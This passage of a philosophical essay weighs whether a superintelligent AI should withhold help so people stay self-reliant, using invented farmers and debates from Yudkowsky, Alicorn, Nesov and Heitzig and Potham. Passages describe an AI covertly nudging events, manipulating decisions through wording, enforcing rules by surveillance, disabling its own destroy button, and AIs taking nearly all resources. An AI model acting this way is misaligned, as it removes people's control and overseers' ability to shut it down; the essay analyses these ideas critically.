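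Yudkowsky replied that judges also reason in complicated ways, but we can predict them because we reason in similar ways. He added that people don't have to understand how the AI arrives at its rules, as long as they can understand the rules. This is a good answer about writing the rules but a weaker one about applying them, because an AI that has to judge every cut hasn't withdrawn. Daniel could plan around its judgments as he would around a fair magistrate's, but he could also try to persuade it to change them, which is the habit the rules were supposed to prevent.

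Another reader argued that people would not control their lives, because the AI would still determine what happened. If it can predict how Daniel will behave under any set of rules, it chooses his future when it chooses the rules. A commenter on the earlier essay described how an AI might go further and act as a special kind of luck, nudging events so slightly that nobody could tell its influence from chance. Daniel could not tell whether such an AI had withdrawn.

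The outcome can still depend on Daniel even if the AI predicts it. Marta can predict that he will milk the cows tomorrow, but he still decides whether to milk them. It matters more whether the AI would have chosen different rules if he were going to behave differently. If it searched through a million sets of rules for one under which Daniel succeeds, it would be topping him up indirectly. His success would still depend on him if the AI chose rules that generally work well for people, without checking how his own life would go. Yudkowsky's defender of self-reliance accepts something similar and would not mind the $250 if the AI had predicted the result in less detail.

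This won't satisfy everyone. One reader wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI dreams up" (FAI, or Friendly AI, was Yudkowsky's term for a safe and benevolent AI). But people have never chosen the basic rules they live under. Nobody chose gravity, for example, and Daniel doesn't feel that it has taken away his control of the farm.

### Who goes without

How much people would lose from the AI's restraint depends on how far it improves the rules before it withdraws. One of Yudkowsky's readers wanted it to fix the biggest problems, such as illness, accidental death, unwanted suffering and asteroids, and then let people have fun. Marta would have little to complain about in that world. She would still have to earn a living, but she wouldn't have spent three years nursing her father. If the AI prevented only human extinction, she would gain almost nothing.

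People may also disagree about which changes are improvements. Yudkowsky denied that his withdrawn AI would be a god ruling over everyone, unless we also want to say that a malevolent god rules us now because we age and die. A commenter replied that ageing and death are not obviously evil and that we don't know enough to say. If the AI's rules are the same for everyone and one of them is about ageing, it can't leave each person to decide this for themselves.

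The case for self-reliance is much stronger when people can recover from a hardship. A farmer who loses a crop may learn to drain his fields, and next year's harvest will mean more to him, but he learns nothing if he dies of an infection. An AI that wanted people to live by their own efforts would therefore have good reason to prevent death and permanent injury while leaving people to face setbacks they can recover from, which would make its restraint far less cruel.

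It would still leave Marta with a struggle she doesn't value, which is the writer Alicorn's complaint about uniform rules. Daniel does benefit when everyone, including Marta, goes without the AI's help. In a bad winter, he can't give in and accept help, because none is on offer, and his neighbours will still need him to help raise their barns. But if he could get most of these benefits by moving to a community of people who feel as he does, it would be hard to justify making Marta go without.

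### Stopping everyone else

Restraint also has to survive other people's attempts to build an AI that offers more. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) raised this problem for the 2004 proposal by Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (SIAI). Hibbard asked how an AI that shut down because it found no coherent volition would prevent anyone else from creating a superintelligence by some other method. He named Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government as well-funded competitors. He also thought that campaigners for a ban on such machines would very likely lose the political argument, because voters would benefit so much from more intelligent technology.

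An AI that withdraws because people want to be self-reliant has the same problem. If it switches itself off, Daniel gets the world he wants only until somebody builds another AI, which might provide everything for everyone or kill them all. This objection is weaker against the AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 picture, which vanishes only when people no longer need it. That AI could stay as long as dangerous rivals remained possible, but it would then have to deal with them.

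At a minimum, the AI would have to stop anyone from building another AI that could wipe out or overpower humanity. This would not keep the world self-reliant. Marta's friends could build a machine that cooks, then one that nurses the sick and one that harvests wheat. None of these could threaten anyone, but after thirty years such machines might provide everything people need. To prevent that, the AI would have to forbid machines for being too useful, which means deciding whether to allow things like dishwashers and Daniel's tractor. That is a much larger job than forbidding machines that are too dangerous.

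The AI could instead limit only its own help and let people build whatever they can, short of something that could overpower it. This needs far less enforcement and fits Yudkowsky's wish for humanity to do its own work, since people would build the machines themselves. But the limit would matter only until people built machines that gave the help the AI was withholding, and Daniel's grandchildren could then end up with the life he had hoped to spare them.

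Even the minimum would require a lot of surveillance. Hibbard mentions, while making a different point, that the US government tried to suppress encryption research. By his account, it threatened George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, with prison after he applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977, but it more or less gave up because so many researchers later published on the subject. A superintelligence would be better than a government at suppressing research, but it would probably have to inspect every computer powerful enough to run a dangerous AI. It could announce a simple rule, such as that computers above a certain size don't work, and people could plan around that as they plan around gravity. However, if someone found a way to run a dangerous AI on a smaller computer, the superintelligence would have to lower the limit or start judging programs one by one.

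In a comment in the 2008 debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Yudkowsky says that a mind more powerful than any other can still be friendly if it doesn't kill people or tell them what to do. But an AI that enforces restraint tells some people what to do. Marta's friends might accept an order not to build something that could end the world, but they would have much less reason to accept one that stops them from building a machine that nurses the sick.

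Some people might act before the new order was in place. Hanson warned, in a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why*, that many people would see an attempt to put the world under an AI's control as "an act of war against them", however fair its makers meant to be. Yudkowsky replied that someone who offers to cut a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who grabs the whole pie. That is true, but people can also fight over what counts as an equal share. Another commenter expected that any group unhappy with the direction of one AI project would rush to finish its own first and might neglect safety. If the builders of a restrained AI announced their plans in advance, people who wanted full provision would have a reason to join that race.

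Enforcement also makes it harder for the AI to withdraw. Once it left, Hibbard's question would apply again, because nothing would stop the next group from building what the AI had forbidden. Any rule that isn't a law of physics needs someone to enforce it, including the rules against murder and plague that Marta would like to keep. The AI could safely leave only when people were able and willing to enforce the rules themselves. They would have to police one another's computers, perhaps permanently, even when someone they loved was ill and a forbidden machine could cure that person.

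## Alicorn's objection: self-reliance for those who want it

A person can have nothing against self-reliance and still object to an AI imposing it on everyone. Alicorn drew this distinction in *Local Ordinances of Fun* (2012), a post on the web forum LessWrong. She was replying to Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for authors and futurists on imagining a world where people might enjoy living.

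The tenth law is about self-reliance. Yudkowsky points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors strung their own bows, whittled their own flutes and played their own music, while imagined utopias tend to give people more and more buttons that do things they don't understand. He advises asking instead what people could accomplish with their own minds and bodies and "tools they understand how to build".

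Alicorn thought this left out what people can do for one another. Buttons work because other people made them work, and even our ancestors ate food others had gathered and used baskets others had woven. She saw nothing wrong with gifts or specialization. She also wondered what would happen if she wanted to play the flute now but wasn't due to whittle one until her seventeenth century of life.

Under the essay, Alicorn posted a conversation with someone called SarahC, who rather liked the idea of living by her own strength. SarahC found helplessness demoralizing and thought that, for many people she knew, the worst thing in life was knowing they weren't good at much. Alicorn answered that she didn't want to stop anyone from living that way, but she didn't find it appealing and would "object to enforcing it". She was good at some things and liked to use tools to do them. She didn't want to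 eat bugs for fifty years in a fake savannah while she worked out how to fire ceramics so that she could cook. If she had to make her own flute, she would just sing, because she would have to be extremely bored to take up whittling.

Playing the flute well already takes years of effort, so a rule that makes a player whittle her own flute first could leave her with less skill of her own. One reader compared the rule to a flute competition that only good singers may enter. Another said that people often enjoy making different things from the ones they enjoy using, and that a beginner's flute might sound awful.

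The fifty years of bugs may seem unfair to Yudkowsky. He asks only that people understand how to build their tools, and his third law is to clear out low-quality drudgery to make room for better challenges. Someone could read a book about kilns and be cooking within a month. But his twentieth law is that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out for themselves doesn't always help them, and an AI that enforced this strictly might withhold the book. The AI would also have to decide what counts as drudgery, which varies from person to person. Alicorn finds whittling a chore, but someone else may enjoy it.

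### Why one list won't suit everyone

Alicorn criticized about a dozen of the laws. Her whole response to the ninth, which says people should look forward to improvements without knowing exactly what they will be, was a scream in capital letters. She explained in the comments that she minds surprises when she can't look up the answer. She doesn't mind coming across blueberries at a market, for example, because she is free to inspect every stall.

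One reader told her that she was something of an anomaly. Another, AdeleneDawner, replied that people who are anomalous in some direction aren't particularly rare. Even if each of the 31 laws suited nearly everyone, the whole list might suit few people. Suppose that each law would make 5% of people miserable, and that hating one law doesn't make someone more likely to hate another. Only about 20% of people would then be content with the whole list (0.95³¹ ≈ 0.20). I made up the 5%, and the list would suit many more people if the same few hated most of the laws.

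Alicorn argued that if everyone has to follow one set of rules forever, the rules need to be unassailable. Otherwise the AI must either alter the minds of people the rules don't suit or leave those people in a world that is wrong for them. She also expected people to resent the restrictions. If an AI could get her out of a difficulty and chose not to, she would feel about it as she did about busywork at school. When an AI withholds something people want, they will know that somebody decided to withhold it, whereas nobody is to blame when the weather ruins Daniel's harvest.

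A reader objected that a proper utopia doesn't necessarily give people everything they want. That is true, but as someone replied, it should then give them something better. Marta may want endless leisure but turn out to prefer a part-time job. An AI that offered her only leisure would then have served her badly, but it doesn't follow that the night shift would be better for her than either.

Alicorn doubted that any list would satisfy everyone, and said only that one of her own might or might not be better than Yudkowsky's. Three days later, *A free Utopia* (2012) cited her uneasiness and proposed replacing the 31 laws with four, which roughly forbid people to harm others, damage their property, restrict their freedom or plot to do so without their permission. An AI would supply goods on request and recommend things people might enjoy. The first reply, apparently from Alicorn, rejected any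 association with the proposal and accused its author of misunderstanding why anyone needs a theory of fun. People can have every freedom and still not know what would make their lives good, so her objection to enforcement doesn't imply that freedom is enough.

### Laws that nobody meant to enforce

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, replied to Alicorn that the laws were emphatically not rules for an AI to enforce. In his view, Yudkowsky's essays train readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias. He wrote that you program an AI with a way of working out what the rules should be, rather than with rules like these. He thought any simple set of rules would run into problems like the ones she had listed, which is a reason not to write the rules by hand.

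Nesov is right about what Yudkowsky intended, but an AI that works out the rules for itself could still arrive at the same rules for everyone. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky suggests this as "one simple solution" to the danger of an AI choreographing people's lives, and under his 2004 proposal, enough people with a strong wish for everyone to be self-reliant could bring it about. Alicorn would still lack a flute, however good the AI's procedure for deciding. Nesov's reply gives her some hope, because an AI that extrapolated everyone's wishes would extrapolate hers too and might notice that she is different.

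Another reader thought Yudkowsky meant only that people would find a life without challenge unsatisfying, not that anyone should provide challenges artificially. The commenter TheOtherDave replied that challenge can be good in general even if not every challenge is good. Hardly anyone would preserve a disease so that people could enjoy defeating it. An AI that withheld flutes would therefore need a reason to think whittling in particular was good for the person who had to do it.

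### Rules fitted to a person who didn't choose them

Will Sawin joked that Alicorn was supposed to complete a singing quest to gain access to flutes. He then suggested, more seriously, that if all she wants is to play the flute, she could have one from the start and earn her other rewards by playing it. He wrote that the rules of the universe "can be adapted to individuals without being chosen by individuals".

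This differs from both global restraint and opt-in assistance. Without asking either of them, the AI would study Marta and put her in a world where she always has enough, and it would put Daniel in one where nothing rescues him from a bad harvest. This has an advantage for Daniel, because the AI never offers him a way round his challenges. Yudkowsky warns in his seventeenth law that having a way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even to people who refuse the way round.

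But this is still enforcement, which is what Alicorn objected to. If the AI judged 99% of people correctly, it would leave about 80 million of the world's eight billion people in lives that didn't suit them, with no way to change the rules. A superintelligence might do much better than 99%, but the people it misjudged would have no way to prove the mistake.

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky praised gravity for not adapting to anyone, and fitted rules also lose that advantage. A farmer who knew the AI matched its help to his temperament could stay in bed all spring, hoping it would decide he was more like Marta. Even if the AI wasn't fooled, he would struggle to learn his own rules by watching his neighbours, because theirs might be different.

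The AI could avoid the worst of this by fitting rules to each person and letting that person change them. That would be opt-in assistance with a well-chosen starting point, and Daniel would again know that help was available.

A commenter called Pavitra made the more general point that if different people live by different rules, some higher rule must determine who lives by which. "Let each person choose" is such a rule, and it applies to everyone, including the villager who thinks that a machine should rescue nobody. Alicorn therefore can't avoid imposing something on him, but he would only have to put up with other people being helped, whereas under his rule Marta would have to go without help herself.

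Another commenter, Bugmaster, suggested that people should be able to limit their own abilities temporarily but never have limits imposed on them. For example, you could turn off your flying device to climb a mountain, as long as you could turn it back on at any time. Alicorn agreed. This would suit most climbers, but it wouldn't give Daniel what he wants, because his family's food in December doesn't really depend on his planting in April if he can turn the AI back on in November.

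### Whether she only minds losing what she has

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Alicorn's complaint sounded mostly like loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than you would enjoy gaining it. In *Harmful Options* (2008), Yudkowsky puts the pain of a loss at 2 to 2.5 times the pleasure of an equal gain. If a stove is worth 10 points to Alicorn, taking it away might feel like losing 20 to 25, while someone who had never owned a stove would only go without the 10.

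Mowshowitz tested this with an example in which today's standard is the worse option. Suppose Alicorn had to cook as she does now when she could have eaten at nine-star restaurants, or play an ordinary flute when she could have had a superior future instrument. That probably wouldn't sound so bad to most of us. AdeleneDawner added that food grown in dirt might look as disgusting to people in the far future as bugs look to us.

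The comparison shows that the bugs make restraint sound worse than it has to be, since an AI could let people keep what they already have. Alicorn replied that she wasn't much interested in how "objectively bad" the bugs were, because she didn't think they were a reasonable prerequisite for anything. Loss aversion also can't explain why Marta objects, because she has never had a machine to do her work and is used to the night shift. If anything, it fits Daniel better, because he is happy with the tractor and vaccines he grew up with and suspicious of most of what might come next.

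### Which tools count as your own strength

Alicorn asked AdeleneDawner whether the idea was that people would keep their existing tools and have to make only the new ones. AdeleneDawner replied that it was, more or less, at least for people from "Old Earth" who would find it traumatic to lose their standard of living. An AI that limited its help in this way would face the baseline problem of knowing which tools count as part of a person's own strength and which count as help.

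Our ancestors don't provide an obvious baseline for self-reliance. The tenth law summarizes Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008). In a later LessWrong discussion of that essay, one reader pointed out that our ancestors already divided work among men, women, children and slaves, and doubted that such people lived by their own strength. For example, someone who eats a deer his brother killed is depending on his brother.

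Yudkowsky's wording would limit people to tools they understand how to build. Daniel can mend his tractor, but he couldn't make the steel or refine the fuel, so he would probably have to give up the tractor. The AI could instead allow any tool that people made, which fits Alicorn's point about what people do for one another. Daniel could then keep his tractor, but he couldn't use an identical one that the AI had built. If the AI published good enough instructions, people could build nearly anything themselves, so this limit might not rule out much.

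Letting people keep whatever they had on the day the AI arrived would be easier to apply, but it would be very unfair. A woman in Zurich would still have a hospital nearby, while a woman in a remote village would still have to walk two days to reach a clinic. If the AI gave them both a hospital, it would be deciding for itself what everyone ought to start with.

Sensitivity to effort is a partial answer, because whether the harvest still depends on Daniel matters more than who made the tractor. By this test, he could use a tractor that triples what he gets from a day's work, but not one that ploughs, sows and reaps while he sleeps. But he could also accept a great deal of help from the AI, including better seed and perfect weather forecasts. He might still refuse them because he wants to understand what he depends on.

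If the AI restrains itself in the same way for everyone, it has to choose one baseline that nearly everyone will find too strict or too generous. If people choose for themselves, Daniel can keep his tractor while a neighbour goes back to horses. This may be the best argument for Alicorn's position, because it would apply even if everyone wanted to be self-reliant.

### A hundred people and three arrangements

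An example with invented numbers helps show how much depends on what people want for others. Of 100 people, 50, like Marta, want full provision. Another 30, like Daniel, want self-reliance for themselves, and the other 20, like the villager, want it for everyone. The table gives the value of each arrangement to one member of each group, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Group | Full provision | Global restraint | Opt-in assistance |
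|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who want provision | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 30 who want self-reliance for themselves | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 who want self-reliance for everyone | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| **Total for all 100** | **630** | **520** | **770** |

Opt-in assistance has the highest total, although it is no group's sole favourite. The 50 each lose only one point compared with their favourite arrangement, perhaps because they have to ask for things. The 30 lose nothing, and the 20 each lose five points because they mind what happens to everyone else.

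The result depends on the 30 being able to ignore help they haven't chosen. If having help available makes doing things unaided less worthwhile to them, even when nobody uses it, they will score lower under opt-in assistance. Opt-in leads full provision by 140 points, so it falls behind if merely knowing that help is available lowers the score of each of the 30 by more than about 4.7 points (140 ÷ 30).

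Opt-in assistance couldn't fall far behind, though. The 30 would also know that help was available under full provision, so their score of 3 presumably already reflects the effect of knowing this. If opt-in assistance is never worse for them than full provision, that knowledge can't lower their opt-in scores by more than 5 points each, and the opt-in total can't drop below 620. It could fall behind only because each of the 50 loses one point by having to ask. Without that loss, the opt-in total would be at least 670, and opt-in would always win.

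Adding up the scores can also produce a strange decision. Suppose the loss is 4.8 points. The 30 get 3.2 each under opt-in assistance, still slightly more than under full provision, and the 20 also prefer opt-in. But the opt-in total is 626, so an AI that chose by total score would pick full provision, overruling half the population to save everyone else one point each.

The sum also assumes that a point means the same for everyone. If a point represented more than three and a half times as much for each of the 20 as for anyone else, global restraint would have the highest total. Nobody knows how to check this, and someone who says he minds terribly about other people's medicine may be telling the truth.

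An AI might also refuse to count preferences about how others live, as Dworkin recommended for governments. If it scored the 20 as though they wanted self-reliance only for themselves, full provision would get 650, restraint 500 and opt-in 850. The 20 would rightly complain that the AI had ignored what they cared about most.

A total also doesn't show how badly some people do. AdeleneDawner touched on this when discussing how much Alicorn hates surprises. She allowed that dust specks in enough people's eyes might be worse than one person's torture, but said that torture, unlike dust specks, never belongs in a utopia. An AI that agreed might first consider whoever is worst off. Full provision and global restraint each leave some people with a score of 2, while opt-in assistance leaves nobody below 4, or below 3.2 when the 30 lose 4.8 points.

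But this standard could also hurt Marta. If one villager were so horrified by other people's rescues that he scored 1 under both opt-in assistance and full provision, an AI that considered only the worst-off person would choose restraint for all 100 villagers.

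## Individuals who set their own level of help

If Marta and Daniel are each to set their own level of help, the AI must serve both without first deciding what they ought to want. Yudkowsky chose not to start with individuals because he feared that the programmers would permanently set the rules between people. Two proposals from 2025 suggest how an AI might still leave decisions to individuals. It could expand what people can do without asking what they want to do, or it could let them make their own decisions even when it can predict them.

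### Counting what a person could do

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI whose aim is to increase human power, by which they mean people's ability to attain many different goals. Their AI neither knows nor guesses which goal Daniel actually has. It considers a long list of things he might want. For each one, it estimates the probability that he would bring it about if he tried, allowing for his mistakes, for other people and for what the AI itself would do. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, his power in bits is:

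W = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The sum in brackets is roughly the number of goals he can count on. If Daniel is certain to attain whichever of eight goals he picks, the sum is 8 and his power is 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes unreliable options count for less. Two certain goals add up to 2, but four goals that he would attain half the time add up to only 4 × 0.25 = 1.

To compare outcomes for several people, the AI divides 1 by the number of goals each person can count on achieving, adds up the results and ranks outcomes with smaller totals higher. If Marta can count on achieving two goals and Daniel eight, the total is 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.625.

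| What the AI does | Marta's goals | Daniel's goals | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 8 | 0.625 |
| Gives Daniel eight more | 2 | 16 | 0.563 |
| Gives Daniel a million more | 2 | 1,000,008 | 0.500 |
| Gives Marta one more | 3 | 8 | 0.458 |
| Takes one from Marta and gives Daniel a million | 1 | 1,000,008 | 1.000 |

The AI would rather give Marta one more goal than give Daniel a million. It would also never take away her last choice between two things, however much Daniel would gain.

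That protection weakens as more people are involved. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives much of the formula from explicit axioms and works out how far the protection extends. With the setting used in the table, it protects a person against the gains of one other person but not of two. If three people have two goals each, their fractions add up to 1.5. Leaving Marta with one goal and giving the others five each lowers the total to 1.4, so the AI would do it. To protect her against the gains of eight billion people, the designers would have to raise each fraction to about the 33rd power, and the AI would then consider almost only the people with the least power.

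The AI also has to compare different moments. Heitzig and Potham raise each moment's total to a power slightly above 1 (1.1 in their simulation) and add up the results, giving later moments a little less weight. Lower scores are better. Suppose Marta and Daniel could take turns, with one having two goals and the other four this year, then swapping next year. Or they could both have two goals this year and four the next. Leaving out the discount for later moments, taking turns scores 2 × 0.75¹·¹ ≈ 1.457 and the other plan 1 + 0.5¹·¹ ≈ 1.467, so the AI would slightly prefer that they take turns. It maximizes people's power only "softly", usually but not always picking the action with the best score, in case the formula leaves out something important about power.

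In a small simulation, this produced help that Daniel might accept. A person stood behind a locked door, and the robot didn't know where they wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

The AI also limits how many options it offers, because people make mistakes when choosing from a long menu. Suppose Marta is 20 times as likely to pick the thing she wants as any one thing she doesn't. The best menu for her has 19 options, according to Heitzig and Potham's formula. But she would get what she wanted only 53% of the time (20 ÷ 38), compared with 83% from a menu of five. Marta might well prefer the shorter menu. The designers could shorten it by penalizing unreliability more heavily, but they would then be deciding for her how much variety is worth.

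### Someone who wants fewer options

Daniel can turn down anything this AI offers him, but getting it to stop offering is harder because it treats the loss of an option as a loss of power.

Heitzig and Potham discuss an extreme case in which the AI could give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases the person's power, since it lets them attain one more goal, but taking it destroys nearly all of their power. The AI therefore provides the pill only if the person will almost certainly not take it.

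A permanent exit from the AI's help works the same way. Suppose Daniel can count on 100 goals with the AI available and 20 without it, the exit itself adds one goal to the 100, and each period counts 1% less than the one before. With these invented numbers, under Heitzig and Potham's calculation, the AI would offer the exit only if his chance of taking it in any one period were below about 1 in 40,000, which means only people with almost no interest in the exit would be offered it.

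Daniel couldn't easily get rid of the AI, either. In another of their examples, the AI can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It usually enables only the pause button, because destroying the AI would permanently deprive people of its help. He could pause the AI in April and restart it in November, which is the arrangement he was trying to avoid.

The designers could change this by letting the AI learn what people want. Heitzig and Potham suggest giving more weight to goals the person seems likely to have, which would make the AI partly an ordinary assistant. If the AI put 90% of the weight on Daniel's wish to live without a safety net, refusing him would leave him with at most 10% of his weighted goals, so it would probably let him go. But the AI would then have to judge whether he really wanted this, and the original proposal was attractive partly because it avoided such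 judgments.

They also suggest designing the AI to assume that it might break down at any time, which would help Daniel even if the AI never learned what he wanted. It would then avoid making people too dependent on it, and would have a reason to make sure that his neighbours could still grow food.

### Decisions that stay your own

Vladimir Nesov, who told Alicorn that the laws of fun were not rules to enforce, argues in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025) that a superintelligence wouldn't make human decisions unnecessary, any more than the laws of physics do. Everything Daniel does already happens through physics, yet he decides when to plant. Nesov thinks Daniel would still be deciding if a superintelligence carried out his actions or knew about them in advance.

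Nesov compares a person to a computer program. A computer that changes what a program does is no longer running that program. Similarly, if an AI rewrote Daniel's brain, the resulting decision wouldn't be Daniel's. People are harder to define than programs, though, because the same person could turn out very differently depending on what happened to them.

Nesov therefore considers all the life stories Daniel might have under different influences. Although each story depends on what happens in it, the whole collection depends only on Daniel. Nesov would exclude the stories in which something rewrites Daniel's brain. Some of the remaining stories contain no superintelligences or "supercompetent swindlers", and in others Daniel gradually gets better at thinking by gentle means. Daniel's decisions across all the remaining stories would show which decisions are legitimately his.

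Nesov intends this to replace proposals like CEV. People would grow into their extrapolated volition and learn to act on it themselves. The AI couldn't do this for them, because with too much help the decisions would no longer be theirs. He writes that "any substantive decisions would still need to be resolved the hard way."

This partly answers the worry that an AI which extrapolates Daniel has done his thinking for him, because on Nesov's account the Daniels in the stories do the thinking. That may not comfort the Daniel in the farmhouse, who hasn't done any of it. Nesov accepts that people might exist only in a superintelligence's imagination, though he adds that some of them might ask for a more concrete form. Daniel would surely ask for one, and he would probably be happier if the AI protected him from swindlers and let him live one story at his own pace.

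The stories may also disagree. If Daniel keeps the farm in 700 out of 1,000 and accepts full provision in the other 300, someone has to decide what that means. Nesov would mostly leave this to the decisions Daniel makes inside the stories. But the Daniels in each group might give more weight to stories about the life they chose. Each answer could then support itself, a circularity much like the one Carlsmith found in asking an idealized self how to idealize.

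Readers of Nesov's earlier post *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024) were more worried about manipulation. One pointed out that an AI could choose a decision for someone, then work out exactly what to tell them so that they would make it. Another said that someone who puts a kettle on the stove controls whether the water boils, even without directing how the heat moves through it. Nesov replied that someone manipulated that strongly is no longer present, so the decision isn't theirs.

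That may be a sensible way to define a decision, but it doesn't stop the manipulation. An AI that wanted to respect Daniel would need to know which influences leave him intact, and Nesov only sketches an answer. Even with a simple offer of help, a superintelligence could probably get most people to accept or refuse through its choice of words. It might do better to make the same short, plain offer to everyone, even if a longer explanation would help some people.

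Another reader thought people would lose their free will by deferring to the AI and never developing skills such as self-control. Nesov answered that he disputed only the claim that people naturally become unnecessary in a superintelligent world. His argument doesn't show that people would remain good at making decisions, which is a large part of what Daniel wants.

### How much there is to go round

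In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), which is mostly a forecast, Nesov thinks it likely that superintelligent AIs will care about humanity just enough to keep it alive, and will take nearly all the resources for themselves. People could still live very well, because the AIs could share their technology using few resources. Such AIs could also aim at non-coercion, letting existing things persist and grow instead of replacing them with whatever the AIs thought best. Daniel's farm could then survive because it already exists.

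People would still have only a small share of the matter in the universe. Nesov puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion and notes that a given amount of matter can do only a limited amount of computing. With such a small share, no human could ever become as capable as the strongest AIs. This would hardly trouble Daniel, who wants one valley, but it would be a much bigger problem for his great-granddaughter if she wanted to become capable enough to live without an AI's protection.

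A limit like this also means that people can't choose their level of help entirely by themselves. Marta can have a machine that cooks and cleans without taking anything from Daniel, but if she takes a galaxy, less is left for others. Someone has to divide the resources first. Heitzig and Potham's AI would usually give two people equal shares, which they could then spend on as much or as little help as they liked.

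### When refusing becomes a choice

An offer of help can harm Daniel even if he never accepts it, and more resources won't solve this problem with opt-in assistance. *Harmful Options* describes a common intuition that seems to conflict with this claim, which is that if someone offers you something worse than what you have, you can just keep what you have.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin challenged this in "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" (1982). According to *Dworkin on Choice*, a summary for a Pomona College philosophy course, he rejected the assumption that an extra option can't make you worse off because you don't have to take it. Later notes from Pomona College describe one of his examples, prenatal testing. Before there were tests for Down's syndrome, having a child with the condition was a matter of chance. Where tests are available and abortion is legal, it becomes partly a matter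 of choice, so other people may hold parents responsible for it, even parents who would never consider an abortion.

Something similar could happen to Daniel if he broke his leg at harvest time. Today his neighbours would bring in the hay, because anyone can have bad luck. Once the AI is available, one of them may ask why they should give up two days when he could have a machine bring it in by lunchtime. Daniel has lost some of his claim to his neighbours' help, even though he hasn't accepted anything from the AI.

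Velleman makes a related argument about euthanasia in *Against the Right to Die* (1992). Once someone invites you to dinner, you can no longer stay at home without turning them down. Similarly, once patients have a right to die, they can no longer stay alive by default. Other people may come to see them as choosing to live and expect them to justify it. Velleman concludes that the right can harm patients even if they choose wisely, though he doesn't weigh this harm against the reasons for having the right.

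He suggests that doctors should perhaps be allowed to provide euthanasia without patients having a right to it. Similarly, an AI could keep the power to rescue Daniel's family but give him no way to ask for help. Nobody could then blame him for not asking. But he also couldn't get antibiotics when he wanted them, and every winter he would suspect that the AI would step in before anyone starved.

The harm is also much smaller in Daniel's case, because having to justify being alive is far worse than having to justify asking for help with the hay. How much it hurts will depend on who is asking. If most of the valley had turned the AI down, his neighbours might never ask him to justify himself.

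Options can also harm someone who has no neighbours. *Harmful Options* applies loss aversion to menus, since picking one dessert out of fourteen means giving up thirteen. A choice also looks worse beside alternatives that are each better in some way. A luxury car seems slow next to a Ferrari and inefficient next to a Prius. Daniel may be proud of his roof until he compares it with one that never leaks and another that was built in an hour.

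People are not necessarily better off with few options. *Do We Have Too Much Choice* argues that neither the psychological evidence nor wider social trends support the view that societies should expand choice only up to a certain point. But that dispute is mainly about how much choice people should have. Daniel could be happy with many options, but he objects to this particular one because it changes what he is doing when he farms.

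Heitzig and Potham's AI would take this into account only if someone had put it on the list of possible goals. The list could include "feed my family without having turned down a rescue", which Daniel can't attain once the AI has offered to rescue him. But the AI would count this as losing one goal, while its help might add 80 goals.

### Promising not to ask

Yudkowsky deals with the dessert problem by ordering quickly, closing the menu and putting it away. Daniel could similarly tell the AI each April to ignore any request for food until the following harvest. What his family ate in December would then depend on what he did in the spring, and he would have no reason to lie awake wondering whether to give in. People could still ask why he had made the promise, but he would have to justify it once a year rather than every evening his family went hungry.

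Daniel would need someone to hold him to his promise. A neighbour might relent when Daniel's family looked thin, but an AI could keep its side of the agreement exactly. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will behave. But holding Daniel to his promise would itself be a form of help, since he would be relying on the AI for his self-control. People who set an alarm clock don't usually feel that the clock got them out of bed, and Daniel may not mind this kind of reliance either.

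Marta could undermine the arrangement by bringing Daniel food that the AI cooked in her kitchen. To prevent this, the AI would have to stop her from giving away her own food. It would be more reasonable for Daniel's promise to bind only him and the AI. He would then have to ask Marta to stay away and hope that she could bring herself to do so.

Emergencies are a harder problem. If Daniel can cancel the promise whenever he likes, it barely binds him, but if he can never cancel it, he may die of something the AI could cure in an afternoon. One compromise is to let him cancel after a period of notice. This would work well for machines that plough, because he could wait a year for one without coming to harm, but it works badly for food. A notice period long enough to make his planting matter is also long enough for his family to starve. With only two weeks' notice, his planting would matter little,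 because the AI could be feeding his family two weeks after he cancelled.

The AI could instead keep the promise but make an exception when someone would otherwise die. Suppose a good harvest gives each person 2,500 calories a day, a failed one gives nothing, and the exception guarantees 1,500. The difference Daniel's work makes would fall from 2,500 calories to 1,000. He would still have good reason to plant, but his family's survival would no longer depend on it. If he wants to be responsible for keeping them alive, any such exception would take that away.

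Asking him to confirm that he wants to cancel wouldn't help much. Heitzig and Potham show that an AI should sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order. For a fairly patient person who gives the wrong order 10% of the time, their first version has the AI ask twice, and their revised version, which counts the delay more fully, has it ask once. Confirmation protects people from orders they give by mistake, but a hungry man who wants bread means his order and will confirm it every time he is asked.

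The AI would then have to decide whether to honour the promise Daniel made in April or his wish in November to break it. When he made the promise, he was calm and well fed, and he was describing the life he wanted. By November, he knows what it is like to hear his daughter ask for food. Of Yudkowsky's conditions, knowing more seems to favour breaking the promise, while being more the person he wishes he were may favour keeping it.

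*An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral*, a reply to Velleman, treats an advance directive as a binding decision that a competent adult makes about her future. A directive about resuscitation usually takes effect when the patient can no longer say what she wants, so no later competent decision conflicts with it. Daniel will still be able to say what he wants in November. If hunger has confused him, the AI has some reason to follow what he said in April. But if he has just changed his mind, it is hard to see why his earlier opinion should count for more than his later one.

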